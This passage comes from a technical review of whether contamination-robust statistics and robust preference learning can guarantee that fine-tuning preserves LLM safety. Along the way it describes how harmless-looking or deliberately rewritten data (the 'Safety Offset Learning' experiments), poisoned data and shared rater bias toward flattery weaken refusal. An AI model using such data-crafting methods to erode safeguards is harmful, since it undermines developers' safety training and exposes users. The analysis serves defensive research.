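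A toy example shows how harmless training data can make a model less safe. Suppose the model answers a request with probability σ(b − wd), where σ is the logistic function, b is the model's general tendency to answer, d is 1 for dangerous requests and 0 for others, and w is the weight the model gives to danger. Let b start at 2 and w at 4.

| General tendency b | Ordinary requests answered | Dangerous requests answered |
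|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Training on ordinary requests with good answers raises b but leaves w unchanged, because d is zero in every example. The model can still recognise danger but complies more and more, much as in Cao's experiments. Robust statistics can't help, because every example pushes b in the same direction and the median push is as harmful as the average one. The toy model also reproduces Fraser's result. If it trained on its own responses, 12% would be refusals of ordinary requests, and the average push on b would be zero.

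If the intended distribution P includes refusals, a dataset without any can be described as contaminated by deletion, but this description doesn't produce a useful guarantee. Suppose 1% of intended examples are refusals of dangerous requests and the dataset has none. Huber's ε would then have to be 100%, by the same reasoning as for mislabelled refusals. The total variation distance from P is only 1%, but that is enough to remove everything a model could learn from the data about dangerous requests. The missing refusals have to come from another source, which may be why replacing harmful examples worked better than discarding them in *FedDetox*.

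*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers another theory of safety loss without harmful examples. It proves that, under three conditions, the curvature of the training loss moves a model in directions that affect safety, even when the training is harmless. This challenges the assumption behind many defences that harmless training can avoid such changes. The paper also proves that, under the same conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

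Cao's results follow a different pattern. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance rose 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. If the damage had grown with the fourth power of the number of steps throughout the run, only about 0.02% of it would have occurred by then. These results don't refute the theorem, because it concerns a loss rather than a compliance rate and may not apply to these runs, but it probably isn't the main explanation for them.

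### Harmless requests that the model would have refused

Some harmless examples weaken refusal much more than others. In the toy model, the strength of an example's push on b equals the probability that the model would have declined the request. That probability is 0.12 for an ordinary request and 0.88, about seven times as high, for a harmless request that looks dangerous.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered harmless requests so that the model tended to refuse them, then fine-tuned it on the altered requests paired with the original harmless answers. They conclude that this erodes safety only if the change from refusing to answering is large and the model has no shortcut for fitting the new answers. A shortcut, such as a fixed surface pattern, would let the model fit those answers without becoming less likely to refuse in general.

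The team tested these conditions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by inserting words that tend to provoke refusals. The table shows three of the nine combinations they tried.

| Inserted words | Harmless requests refused before training | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random place | 33% | 11% |
| Four, at random places | 91% | 69% |
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |

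The model can learn to ignore the words when they always come at the end, but when they are scattered, the easiest way to fit the answers is apparently to refuse less. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 69% and 5% is large for datasets with the same requests, words and answers.

They then rewrote whole requests to leave no obvious shortcut. Llama Guard flagged none of the rewritten examples. On a five-point harmfulness scale, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.82 after training on these examples, 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The score for ordinary data is surprisingly low, given that the same model complied with at least 34% of harmful requests after every Alpaca run in Cao's study, although the two studies used different tests and training settings.

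The share of rewritten examples doesn't predict the damage well. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising the share from 10% to 100% increased the attack success rate from 11% to 94%, with most of the rise coming above 70%. But when the team kept 1,000 rewritten examples and added up to 2,000 maths problems or dialogue summaries, the rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture, even though rewritten examples made up as little as a third of the data. As with openly harmful data, the number of examples seems to matter, and adding unrelated clean data does little to reduce their effect.

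Wang and colleagues built these datasets deliberately and separately for each model, so their results don't show how often such data occurs naturally. But a well-meaning developer could easily create something similar. Over-cautious models sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. A developer who collects such questions and adds helpful answers is correcting a real fault, and every example belongs to the intended distribution. Whether the model also starts answering dangerous requests may depend on the available shortcuts, which the developer cannot measure before training.

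### Can "clean" mean "does no damage"?

The best defence of Huber's model is to count any example that lowers safety as contamination, however innocent it looks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take this approach explicitly in *DataShield*, citing Huber's model and treating a harmless-looking dataset as a mixture of a benign part and a harmful part. Like Cao's team, they find that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests but have become more compliant, so they score each example by how far it would move the model towards compliance.

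The scores pick out examples with very different effects. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B complied with 12.75% of requests on a test called DirectHarm4. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised this rate to 63.75%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 1.5%. Judging examples by their content worked much less well. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest raised the rate to 66.75%, compared with 37% for random Dolly examples.

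If the harmful part of the data were a small, separate fraction, removing it should restore the original model's safety. Zhang's team removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model and data | Original model | All data | 20% removed | Share of the rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
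| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |

The table omits Qwen on Dolly because some of its published results are identical to Llama 3's, possibly because of a copying error. In every row, removing a fifth of the data undid more than a fifth of the damage, so the damage is partly concentrated in those examples. But much of the damage remained, especially with Dolly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which fits poorly with their two-part mixture.

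In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on Tulu 3, a much larger dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers, then tested models on harmful requests with added text optimised to make them comply. Qwen 3 1.7B complied 47.7% of the time after training on the full dataset and 37.0% after training on the filtered one. Its compliance rate was 52.0% after removing a random 20%, and 47.3% after removing the examples a language model judged least safe. Gradient filtering also reduced compliance in three other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 11.7% to 7.0%.

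Removing more data didn't help further. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3% with 20% of the data removed, but was 39.0% with 40% removed. The larger cut probably took out examples that supported safety. Even the 20% cut removed some plain refusals of illegal requests, which developers would want to keep. The scores are therefore useful for filtering but don't cleanly separate good examples from bad ones.

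Defining contamination by its effect also makes it depend on the model. The maths problems that damaged OLMo-2-13B in Cao's study would be contaminated for that model and clean for the others. Earlier training matters too. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B different sets of 5,000 safety examples before fine-tuning it on Alpaca. Its harmfulness score was 44.7% when the safety examples resembled Alpaca and 39.7% when they didn't. The dependence is only partial, since the data Reddy's team filtered using scores from one small Qwen model also helped Llama and OLMo models. But P and ε would no longer describe the dataset alone, and a developer who changed the learning rate to make training more robust might also change which examples counted as clean.

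The more serious problem is circularity. Suppose that including example i lowers a model's safety by aᵢ percentage points, and that these effects roughly add up. If we count every example with aᵢ above zero as contaminated, then it is true by definition that clean data can't reduce safety. In the toy model, every ordinary request with a good answer would be contaminated, so ε would be 100%.

The developer could instead set a cutoff τ and call an example contaminated only if aᵢ exceeds it. Together, n clean examples could still cause up to nτ points of damage. If τ is 0.005 points, 10,000 examples could cause 50 points of damage even though none of them counts as contaminated. No choice of τ solves this unless something else limits the total effect of the clean data, and the guarantee would then depend mainly on that limit.

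The effect-based definition still gives developers a useful hypothesis to test. It predicts that scores calculated before training will identify a small set of examples whose removal preserves safety. Zhang's results for Llama 3 come close to this on Alpaca but fall well short on Dolly.

### The same cases under the Byzantine model

Clients who fine-tune on Alpaca or on maths problems follow the training procedure, so they all count as honest in the Byzantine model. If all of their updates raise the general tendency to answer, as in the toy model, then the average that robust aggregation is meant to recover raises it too. The theory measures success by the honest clients' average loss, which has the same gap as Huber's P if none of their data contains refusals.

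Redefining bad clients by their effect on safety works even less well than redefining bad examples. If ordinary instruction data weakens refusal, as in most of Cao's experiments, nearly every client would count as Byzantine, far above the limit of one half. Excluding them would also remove the training the developer wanted. The model could apply if one or two clients held most of the outliers that Guan's team identified and the other clients' data did little harm, but Guo's results with random examples suggest that the second condition may not hold.

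## Which guarantees hold for noisy human preferences?

Researchers have applied contamination theory to alignment most directly in preference learning, where each label is a choice between two responses and an error is the wrong choice. Several methods have proofs that a limited share of wrong labels does limited damage. These proofs cover errors that conflict with the rest of the data, but not errors that most raters share, because no method can tell a shared error from a preference using the labels alone.

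### How hard one wrong label pulls

The Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier gives a rater's chance of preferring response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. DPO minimizes −log σ(g), where the margin g is the model's own estimate of the difference in reward between the response labelled better and the other one. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label. Each training step moves the model towards the response labelled better and away from the other one, with a pull proportional to

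σ(−g) = 1/(1 + e^g)

A pair has little effect on training if the model already ranks it as labelled, but nearly the maximum effect if the model confidently ranks it the other way.

Suppose a model has learned to prefer refusing a dangerous request by a margin of 4, which corresponds to a 98.2% chance that a rater would choose the refusal. If a rater then clicks the wrong button, the margin for that pair is −4 and its pull is 0.982. A correctly labelled pair with the same responses has a pull of 0.018, so the one error cancels out e⁴, or about 55, correct labels.

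One remedy is to limit how much each preference pair can influence the reward model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) adds a correction δᵢ to each pair's margin and a penalty λ|δᵢ| to the loss. At the optimal δᵢ, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin is at most λ in magnitude.

A redescending loss goes further, because the pull of a pair falls back towards zero as the model assigns its label a lower probability. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that ordinary DPO and four variants lack this property, which their own loss, Hölder-DPO, has. Hölder-DPO multiplies the pull by σ(g)^γ, and they set γ to 2 in most experiments.

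| Margin of the pair as labelled | Ordinary DPO | Capped (λ = 0.3) | Redescending (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |

With the cap, the slip cancels about 17 correct labels instead of 55. With the redescending loss, about 55 such slips would cancel one correct label.

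The redescending loss also discounts a correct label that contradicts a mistaken model. If the model already prefers to comply by a margin of 4, a label in favour of refusal has almost no effect. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference copy, so every margin is zero and all pairs have equal influence. The majority of labels on similar requests therefore determines early on which labels will later look like outliers. If the local contamination rate on dangerous requests is above one half, the loss will discount the correct labels instead of the wrong ones.

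### What each guarantee assumes

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) uses the closest match to Huber's own model. It applies his mixture to the label of each pair separately and leaves the requests and responses unchanged, so the assumption limits the contamination rate for each pair as well as the overall rate. A dataset with 1% wrong labels would violate this assumption if all of them were on dangerous requests that raters usually mislabel.

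Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also say they use Huber's model, but their attacker inspects the dataset and then changes up to εN of its N pairs in any way, including the responses. This is strong contamination, which allows the attacker to concentrate all εN changes on one kind of request.

Bukharin and colleagues assume that only s of the n pairs have a bias δᵢ, which is bounded but otherwise arbitrary. Fujisawa and colleagues mix clean pairs with pairs whose labels are reversed, so their Q is much narrower than Huber's. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) allows any fixed set of pairs to have reversed labels and estimates a reliability weight for every pair.

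| Work | Method | What the proof covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Squared loss instead of log loss | Loss of average reward is of order ε, plus sampling error | ε below one half; data that cover the best policy |
| Mandal and colleagues | Drop the least likely pairs, then choose a policy cautiously | Loss of average reward is of order ε, √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on coverage | Linear rewards; known ε; coverage |
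| Bukharin and colleagues | Penalised correction for each pair | Reward estimates converge | Share of biased labels shrinks to zero |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Redescending loss | Influence of a confidently contradicted label goes to zero | ε below one half; a model that can fit the clean data exactly |
| Luo and colleagues | Reliability weight for each pair | Direction of preference and most reversed labels are recovered | Linear rewards; a good initial fit; margins that grow with the data |

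The redescending property describes the first-order effect of a very small amount of contamination, and only in the limit where the model is certain that the label is wrong. It doesn't bound how far a trained model moves when 25% of the labels are wrong. To estimate the clean distribution under heavier contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a correct model would give reversed labels a negligible probability. That assumption can't hold for close calls. If careful raters split 60 to 40, a correct model would give even the less popular label a probability of 40%.

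### Coverage decides how useful the bounds are

The result from Weng and colleagues limits how much average reward the trained model loses compared with the best one. Leaving out constants, the loss is at most

C · ( √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + ε )

where |Π| is the number of candidate models, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures coverage. C is large when the responses that the best model would give are rare in the data.

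As with the median, more labels shrink the sampling term but not the ε term. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, had earlier proved a bound with √ε rather than ε for the same kind of training. At 1% contamination, the newer analysis reduces that term from 0.1 to 0.01. The term can't shrink much further, because even estimating a single average under Huber contamination has an unavoidable error of order ε.

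Zhou and colleagues chose squared loss because it cannot exceed 1 on a single pair, whereas the log loss on a mislabelled pair has no upper limit. The method also doesn't require the value of ε.

Independent flips at a known rate ε leave no ε term that persists as the data grows, as in the earlier toy case. In Weng and colleagues' analysis, the flips only multiply the sampling term by 1/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 15%, this factor is 1.43, so a developer needs about twice as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

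Both versions of the bound apply to average reward, so they can allow a model to fail on every request of a rare type. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and dangerous requests make up 1% of the total, a model that complies with all of them loses at most 0.01 in average reward, which the bound permits at 1% contamination.

In Mandal and colleagues' analysis, coverage affects how fast the loss grows with contamination. They assume that reward is a linear function of d numerical features of each response. Their method alternates between fitting a reward model and dropping the fraction ε of pairs that are least likely under the current fit. It then picks a policy that does well even under pessimistic reward estimates consistent with the data. Ignoring constants, the loss is nearly proportional to ε if the response pairs differ enough in every direction of the feature space. Under weaker conditions,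 which require coverage only of what the target policy does, the loss is of order √ε or ε^(1/4). At 1% contamination (ε = 0.01), √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32.

The strong condition would be hard to meet for safety. The theorem requires ξ, which measures how much the pairs vary in the least varied direction, to be at least five times the contamination rate ε. Suppose only 1% of pairs compare a refusal with a compliant answer, and the two answers in those pairs differ by one unit in that direction. Then ξ is at most 1%, and the theorem covers contamination only up to 0.2%.

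The weaker conditions avoid this problem, but their bounds include large multipliers. One bound for a single-step task is proportional to d^(3/2)·√ε. With 100 features and 1% contamination, that expression equals 100, but any two policies can differ by at most 20 under the paper's reward scaling. Even ignoring the remaining constants, the bound is informative only below about 0.04% contamination. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

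Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated rewards by a constant times

4s/n + C₀K/n

where s is the number of biased labels, K is the number of separate rewards to estimate and C₀ is a constant. As long as s is no larger than K, the biased labels don't change the rate at which the error shrinks. This is a guarantee about a count, of the kind that the fine-tuning experiments seemed to call for. But natural errors don't stay fixed in number as a dataset grows. If 1% of labels are biased, 4s/n stays at 0.04 however many labels the developer collects.

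In practice, their method did beat standard training on simulated robot control under three kinds of label error, including one where simulated raters gave too much weight to the end of each clip. A version for DPO also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2 7B, as judged by Claude 3.

### Can a method find the wrong labels?

Most datasets have one label per pair, which limits what any method can detect. Luo and colleagues proved that, even if the true reward margin d is known and reversed labels are as common as correct ones, the best possible test of whether a single label is reversed has an error rate of

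1/(1 + e^|d|)

The test errs 40% of the time on a pair that would split careful raters 60 to 40, and 1.8% of the time on a pair with a margin of 4. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires every margin to be about log n or larger. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2, and at that margin only one careful rater in 10,000 would disagree with the others.

Their method can recover the overall direction of the preferences even when a fixed share of labels is reversed, a case Bukharin and colleagues' theory doesn't cover. But the theorem assumes that margins grow faster than log n, so raters would have to become increasingly certain as the dataset grows. It also requires an initial fit that points in the right direction. Ordinary DPO provides one when errors are unrelated to the content and the data are symmetric, but Luo and colleagues note that a minority of errors tied to a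 particular feature can prevent this.

In their simulations, when errors were tied to a feature and the data were unevenly distributed, the angle between the estimated and true preference directions averaged 0.57 for their method, compared with 0.59 for ordinary DPO and 0.15 when the labels were correct. Their method did best of those tested but removed very little of the directional error.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 pairs with randomly flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which another reward model preferred each method's response to that of ordinary DPO trained without flipped labels. PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects individual pairs.

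| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DPO corrected for the known flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both pair-by-pair methods withstood 30% random flips, but probably not by finding the errors. Reliability weighting flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it was no better than chance at correcting flipped pairs rather than correct ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. It is more likely that training less hard on contradicted pairs helps in general. Luo and colleagues say their theorems don't cover the settings they used for the language model.

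Fujisawa and colleagues' method also estimates the contamination rate. Its estimate for HH-RLHF is about 25%, which matches the error rate implied by the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers if both groups err equally often. The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on γ. When the team flipped 40% of the labels in a test, the method estimated 24% contamination with γ = 2, the value used for HH-RLHF, and 44% with γ = 8.

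Some of the HH-RLHF pairs that the method flagged may have no right answer. Among flagged pairs for requests that a model should refuse, the team found that both responses often supplied the requested information. Correcting the label on such a pair can't teach refusal. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so if the data never compare a refusal with a compliant answer, adding 10 to the reward of every compliant answer wouldn't change the fit.

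### What happens when labels are swapped on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how quickly a reward model degrades as the share of wrong labels in its training data grows. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

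The average margin between the better and worse response halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. With 10% swapped, the DeBERTa model already ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

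The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer response A, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, the share preferring A in the data is

0.837 × 0.9 + 0.163 × 0.1 = 77%

and the margin falls to 1.2, a little over half. Response A still comes out ahead, as it would for any random swap rate below 50%, so accuracy need not fall at all with enough data. A reward model with smaller margins also gives the language model a weaker push in the right direction. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point.

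Random swaps are therefore a fairly mild test. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Luo and colleagues' limit implies that errors on close comparisons are also the hardest to detect. So 16.3% is only an upper bound on DeBERTa's threshold breakdown point for losing half its margin.

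Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. If the rate was 12.5%, the total error rates at the halfway points would be about 25% for DeBERTa and 37% for Gemma.

To see the effect on a language model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best response to each prompt. He scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Their advantage over random choices shrank as the swap rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. But every reward model, including the one trained on 50% swapped labels, gave its own picks higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. The model trained on 50% swapped labels had partly learned to rank responses by length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a good fit to preference data gives no guarantee once developers optimise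 a model against the fitted reward.

Asking raters to check their own labels may not help much. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the screen showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. The workers didn't object in 91% of these trials, and often justified a choice they hadn't made. This shows that a later review by the same person is a weak test, but not how many labels were wrong, since the swap didn't affect the labels.

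### When most raters make the same error

Every method above treats errors as departures from the pattern in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what that pattern is. Let ω be the probability, in the data, that the label on a given pair favours response A. They proved that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average, over the pairs compared, of

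KL( ω ‖ σ(r_A − r_B) )

where KL is a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Training therefore pulls the reward model towards ω, and a flexible enough model with enough data will reproduce it. The formula contains no separate term for what raters should have preferred. If 55% of them choose a flattering answer over a candid one, 55% is the target.

An error that most raters share is thus part of the quantity that the method estimates, not contamination of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* likewise treats flattery as a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling. Robust training could even make matters worse, because the candid minority would be the outliers. Under the redescending loss, their labels would lose influence as the model's confidence in the flattering response grew.

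The same problem is why ε must be below one half. If 30% of the labels on a question are wrong, the data look the same as if the opposite answer were true and 70% were wrong. Luo and colleagues' objective has this symmetry, since reversing every label and replacing each weight w with 1−w leaves it unchanged. Their method resolves the ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which in effect assumes that the majority is right.

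Hiring more raters for each pair helps only with independent errors. If each rater errs 25% of the time independently, a majority of five is wrong about 10% of the time. If all five err on the same quarter of the pairs, the majority is wrong 25% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can produce this kind of correlation by making raters drift in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement won't remove that bias, and they could penalise the few raters who hadn't drifted.

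A developer can still define the intended distribution P as the judgements of careful experts and treat the shared error as contamination. But measuring ε would then require labels from those experts, and no method that relies on crowd labels alone could correct the shared error where it has reversed the majority.

### Breakdown points of votes and rankings

When several people rank the same responses, a developer needs a rule for combining their rankings. A standard choice is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with theirs on the fewest pairs of responses, on average. It is a kind of median, so it might share the median's breakdown point of one half.

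*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) shows that a consensus ranking can be very fragile. Because rankings can't move infinitely far apart, the paper measures robustness with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest change to the distribution of votes that can move the consensus by at least a chosen distance. In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the distribution reversed the order of more than half the pairs.

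For example, in a vote between two options, the earlier 60% majority for refusal could survive changes to just under 10% of the votes, but changing 2% would turn a 52% majority into a tie. With more items, one voter can affect many close contests at once. Suppose four responses have a consensus order in which each of the six pairs has 52% support. If slightly more than 2% of voters switch from that order to its reverse, all six majorities flip, and the consensus order does too.

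The fragility therefore comes mainly from near-ties. The consensus withstands a large attack when almost everyone submits the same ranking, but if the votes are split between two rankings that differ only in one neighbouring pair, a small change to the votes can swap that pair and little else. Using a different distance between rankings doesn't solve the problem, since none of the distances Goibert and colleagues compared was more robust in every case.

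One proposal is to allow ties in the result. The procedure takes an ordinary consensus and groups together items that the voters barely separate, so an attacker has to do more than tip a close contest to change the result. In the reported experiments, this made the consensus more robust without sacrificing its precision. For safety labels, it would mean recording some comparisons between refusing and complying as unresolved, and a developer would have to decide separately what the model should do in those cases.

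## What kind of guarantee could cover naturally occurring harm?

Statisticians have studied several assumptions between independent random flips, which are too mild a model of natural errors, and Huber's arbitrary Q, which is often too harsh. A developer can also certify that no k examples could change an output, which requires no description of the errors, or audit the data and measure how much bad data the model tolerates.

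### Label noise with a ceiling

In the Massart noise model, every input x has one correct label, and the dataset's label is wrong with probability η(x). This probability can vary between inputs but never exceeds a ceiling η below one half, and the errors are independent. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler et al., 2020) gives crowdsourcing as an example. If an agency hands out labelling tasks at random and a fifth of its workers are prejudiced, those workers can mislabel any input they receive but can't choose their inputs, so every input has at most a 20% chance of a wrong label.

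Under this assumption the correct label is always the more likely one, so enough labels for each input would reveal it, and no error of size ε remains as the data grows. Practical methods achieve less. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient method for linear classifiers that works for any distribution of inputs. Its predictions disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of at most η + a, where the user chooses the small excess a. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of examples needed to about 1/(γ²a²), where γ is the gap between the two classes. This matches the best known result for purely random flips.

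This guarantee is weak for safety because η is the highest labeling error rate on any input. Suppose that raters mislabel 2% of ordinary requests and 40% of dangerous ones, and that 1% of requests are dangerous. The average labeling error rate is 2.4%, but the guarantee allows a classifier an error rate of 40%. A classifier that got every dangerous request wrong and everything else right would disagree with only 2.6% of the labels, so it would easily meet the guarantee. Chen's team showed that a broad class of algorithms, including every method then known for this problem, cannot in general get close to the best achievable error efficiently.

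They also found that uneven noise can harm a group whose own labels are fairly clean. In experiments on census data, adding noise outside a minority group made some standard methods predict much worse for that group. Their method avoided this.

Natural data would violate the noise model's assumptions wherever most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring flattery to candour. On those inputs the labelling error rate η(x) is above one half, so collecting more labels makes the wrong answer more certain.

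### Limits within groups of inputs

A limit on the overall contamination rate may not be enough to make learning possible, even in a simple problem. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, considered fitting a line through the origin whose slope is either R or −R. Suppose 99% of the inputs are 0, which reveal nothing about the slope, and 1% are 1. An adversary who chooses which 1% of the responses to corrupt can corrupt every informative one, and no method can then recover the slope.

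If the corrupted 1% is chosen at random instead, about 99% of the informative responses remain uncorrupted. For this case the team gave an efficient method whose error, given enough data, is of order ησ√log(1/η), where η is the corruption rate and σ is the size of the ordinary noise. At η = 1% that is about 0.02σ, however large R is. But the problem becomes impossible again if the adversary can also change the inputs of a random 1% of examples, because it can then move every bad example to the rare input.

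Chat logs resemble the impossible case because harmful conversations contain their own dangerous requests, so the bad examples are concentrated on the kind of input where good ones are scarce. Mislabelling a preference pair, by contrast, leaves its request unchanged.

A developer could therefore assume a limit ε_g on the local contamination rate in each group g of inputs. For the earlier toy problem of estimating how many raters prefer refusal, with G groups and n_g labels in group g, all the estimates are within

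ε_g + √( ln(2G/δ) / 2n_g )

of the truth at once, with probability at least 1−δ. With 100 groups and δ at 5%, the second term is 20 percentage points for a group with 100 labels and 2 points for one with 10,000. Rare groups need their own data collection.

This bound covers simple averages computed separately for each group. A neural network, however, shares its parameters across groups, and emergent misalignment shows that bad examples in one field can change answers in another. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, and few people would have thought to make "questions about the sea" a group before Dubiński's team trained models on poisoned fish recipes.

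### Data that is missing for a reason

Some natural harm arises because good examples never reach the dataset. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) presents two models that combine missing data with Huber's mixture. In both, a fraction 1−ε of the records come from the intended distribution P, and each value in them is visible with probability q, regardless of what it is. In the arbitrary model, the other records can be anything. In the realisable model, they are also drawn from P, but whether a value is visible may depend on the value itself.

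For a single measurement, the realisable model is equivalent to requiring that the chance of seeing a value lie between q(1−ε) and q(1−ε) + ε, whatever the value is. Ma and colleagues applied this to an income survey in which people with low or high incomes responded less often. At every income level, between 60% and 85% of people responded, which gives q = 0.8 and ε = 0.25.

The table shows how much squared error the contamination adds to an estimated mean for those values of q and ε, calculated from their formulas. The figures are multiples of the variance and leave out constant factors.

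| Assumption about P | Arbitrary model | Realisable, 10,000 records | Realisable, 1 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Any distribution with finite variance | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the realisable model with normal data, the error goes to zero as the dataset grows, even when most records are contaminated. In the arbitrary model, no estimate is possible once ε reaches q/(1+q), or 44% here. The realisable model does better because hiding values can't create extreme ones, so the most extreme visible values still carry information about where P is centred. This works only if the analyst knows the shape of P's tails, which is why the error stays at 0.17 in the second row.

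It also takes a lot of data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, call the realisable model an analogue of Massart noise and give the main cost of reaching a small error d as roughly

exp( ( log(1/(1−ε)) / d )² )

records. With ε = 0.25, the expression is about 4,000 for an error of 0.1 standard deviations and 2 × 10¹⁴ for an error of 0.05. The formula leaves out a constant in the exponent, so these numbers show only how steep the growth is.

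The realisable model fits the earlier example of a filter that removes refusals for mentioning weapons, as long as a known minimum share of them gets through. If the filter removes all of them, the minimum is zero and ε is 100%. The model also assumes that the analyst can see where values are missing, but a web crawl contains no marker for a page that nobody collected. It doesn't cover harmful replies either, because they aren't draws from P. A dataset with both harmful replies and missing refusals needs the arbitrary model, which has a larger error and a breakdown point.

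### Certificates for any k examples

A certificate based on voting makes no assumption about where bad examples come from. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced the method for image classifiers. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of S separate parts, called shards. The developer trains one model on each shard, and the models vote on every output. Adding or removing one example affects one shard and so changes at most one vote. If the winning output has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, no k such changes can alter the result when

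V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

With 20 shards and a vote of 15 to 5, the certificate holds up to k = 4, because five changed votes could produce a tie. If a dataset contains at most four bad examples, the majority vote is the same as it would have been without them, whether they came from an attacker or a tired rater.

The margin can't exceed the number of shards, which severely limits k. Even if the models vote unanimously, a developer needs more than 2εN shards to tolerate a fraction ε of N examples, so each shard has fewer than 1/(2ε) examples. At 1% contamination, each shard has fewer than 50 examples, and at 5%, fewer than 10. Models trained on such small shards are weak. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images, the original method certified at least half of the test images against only nine insertions or deletions.

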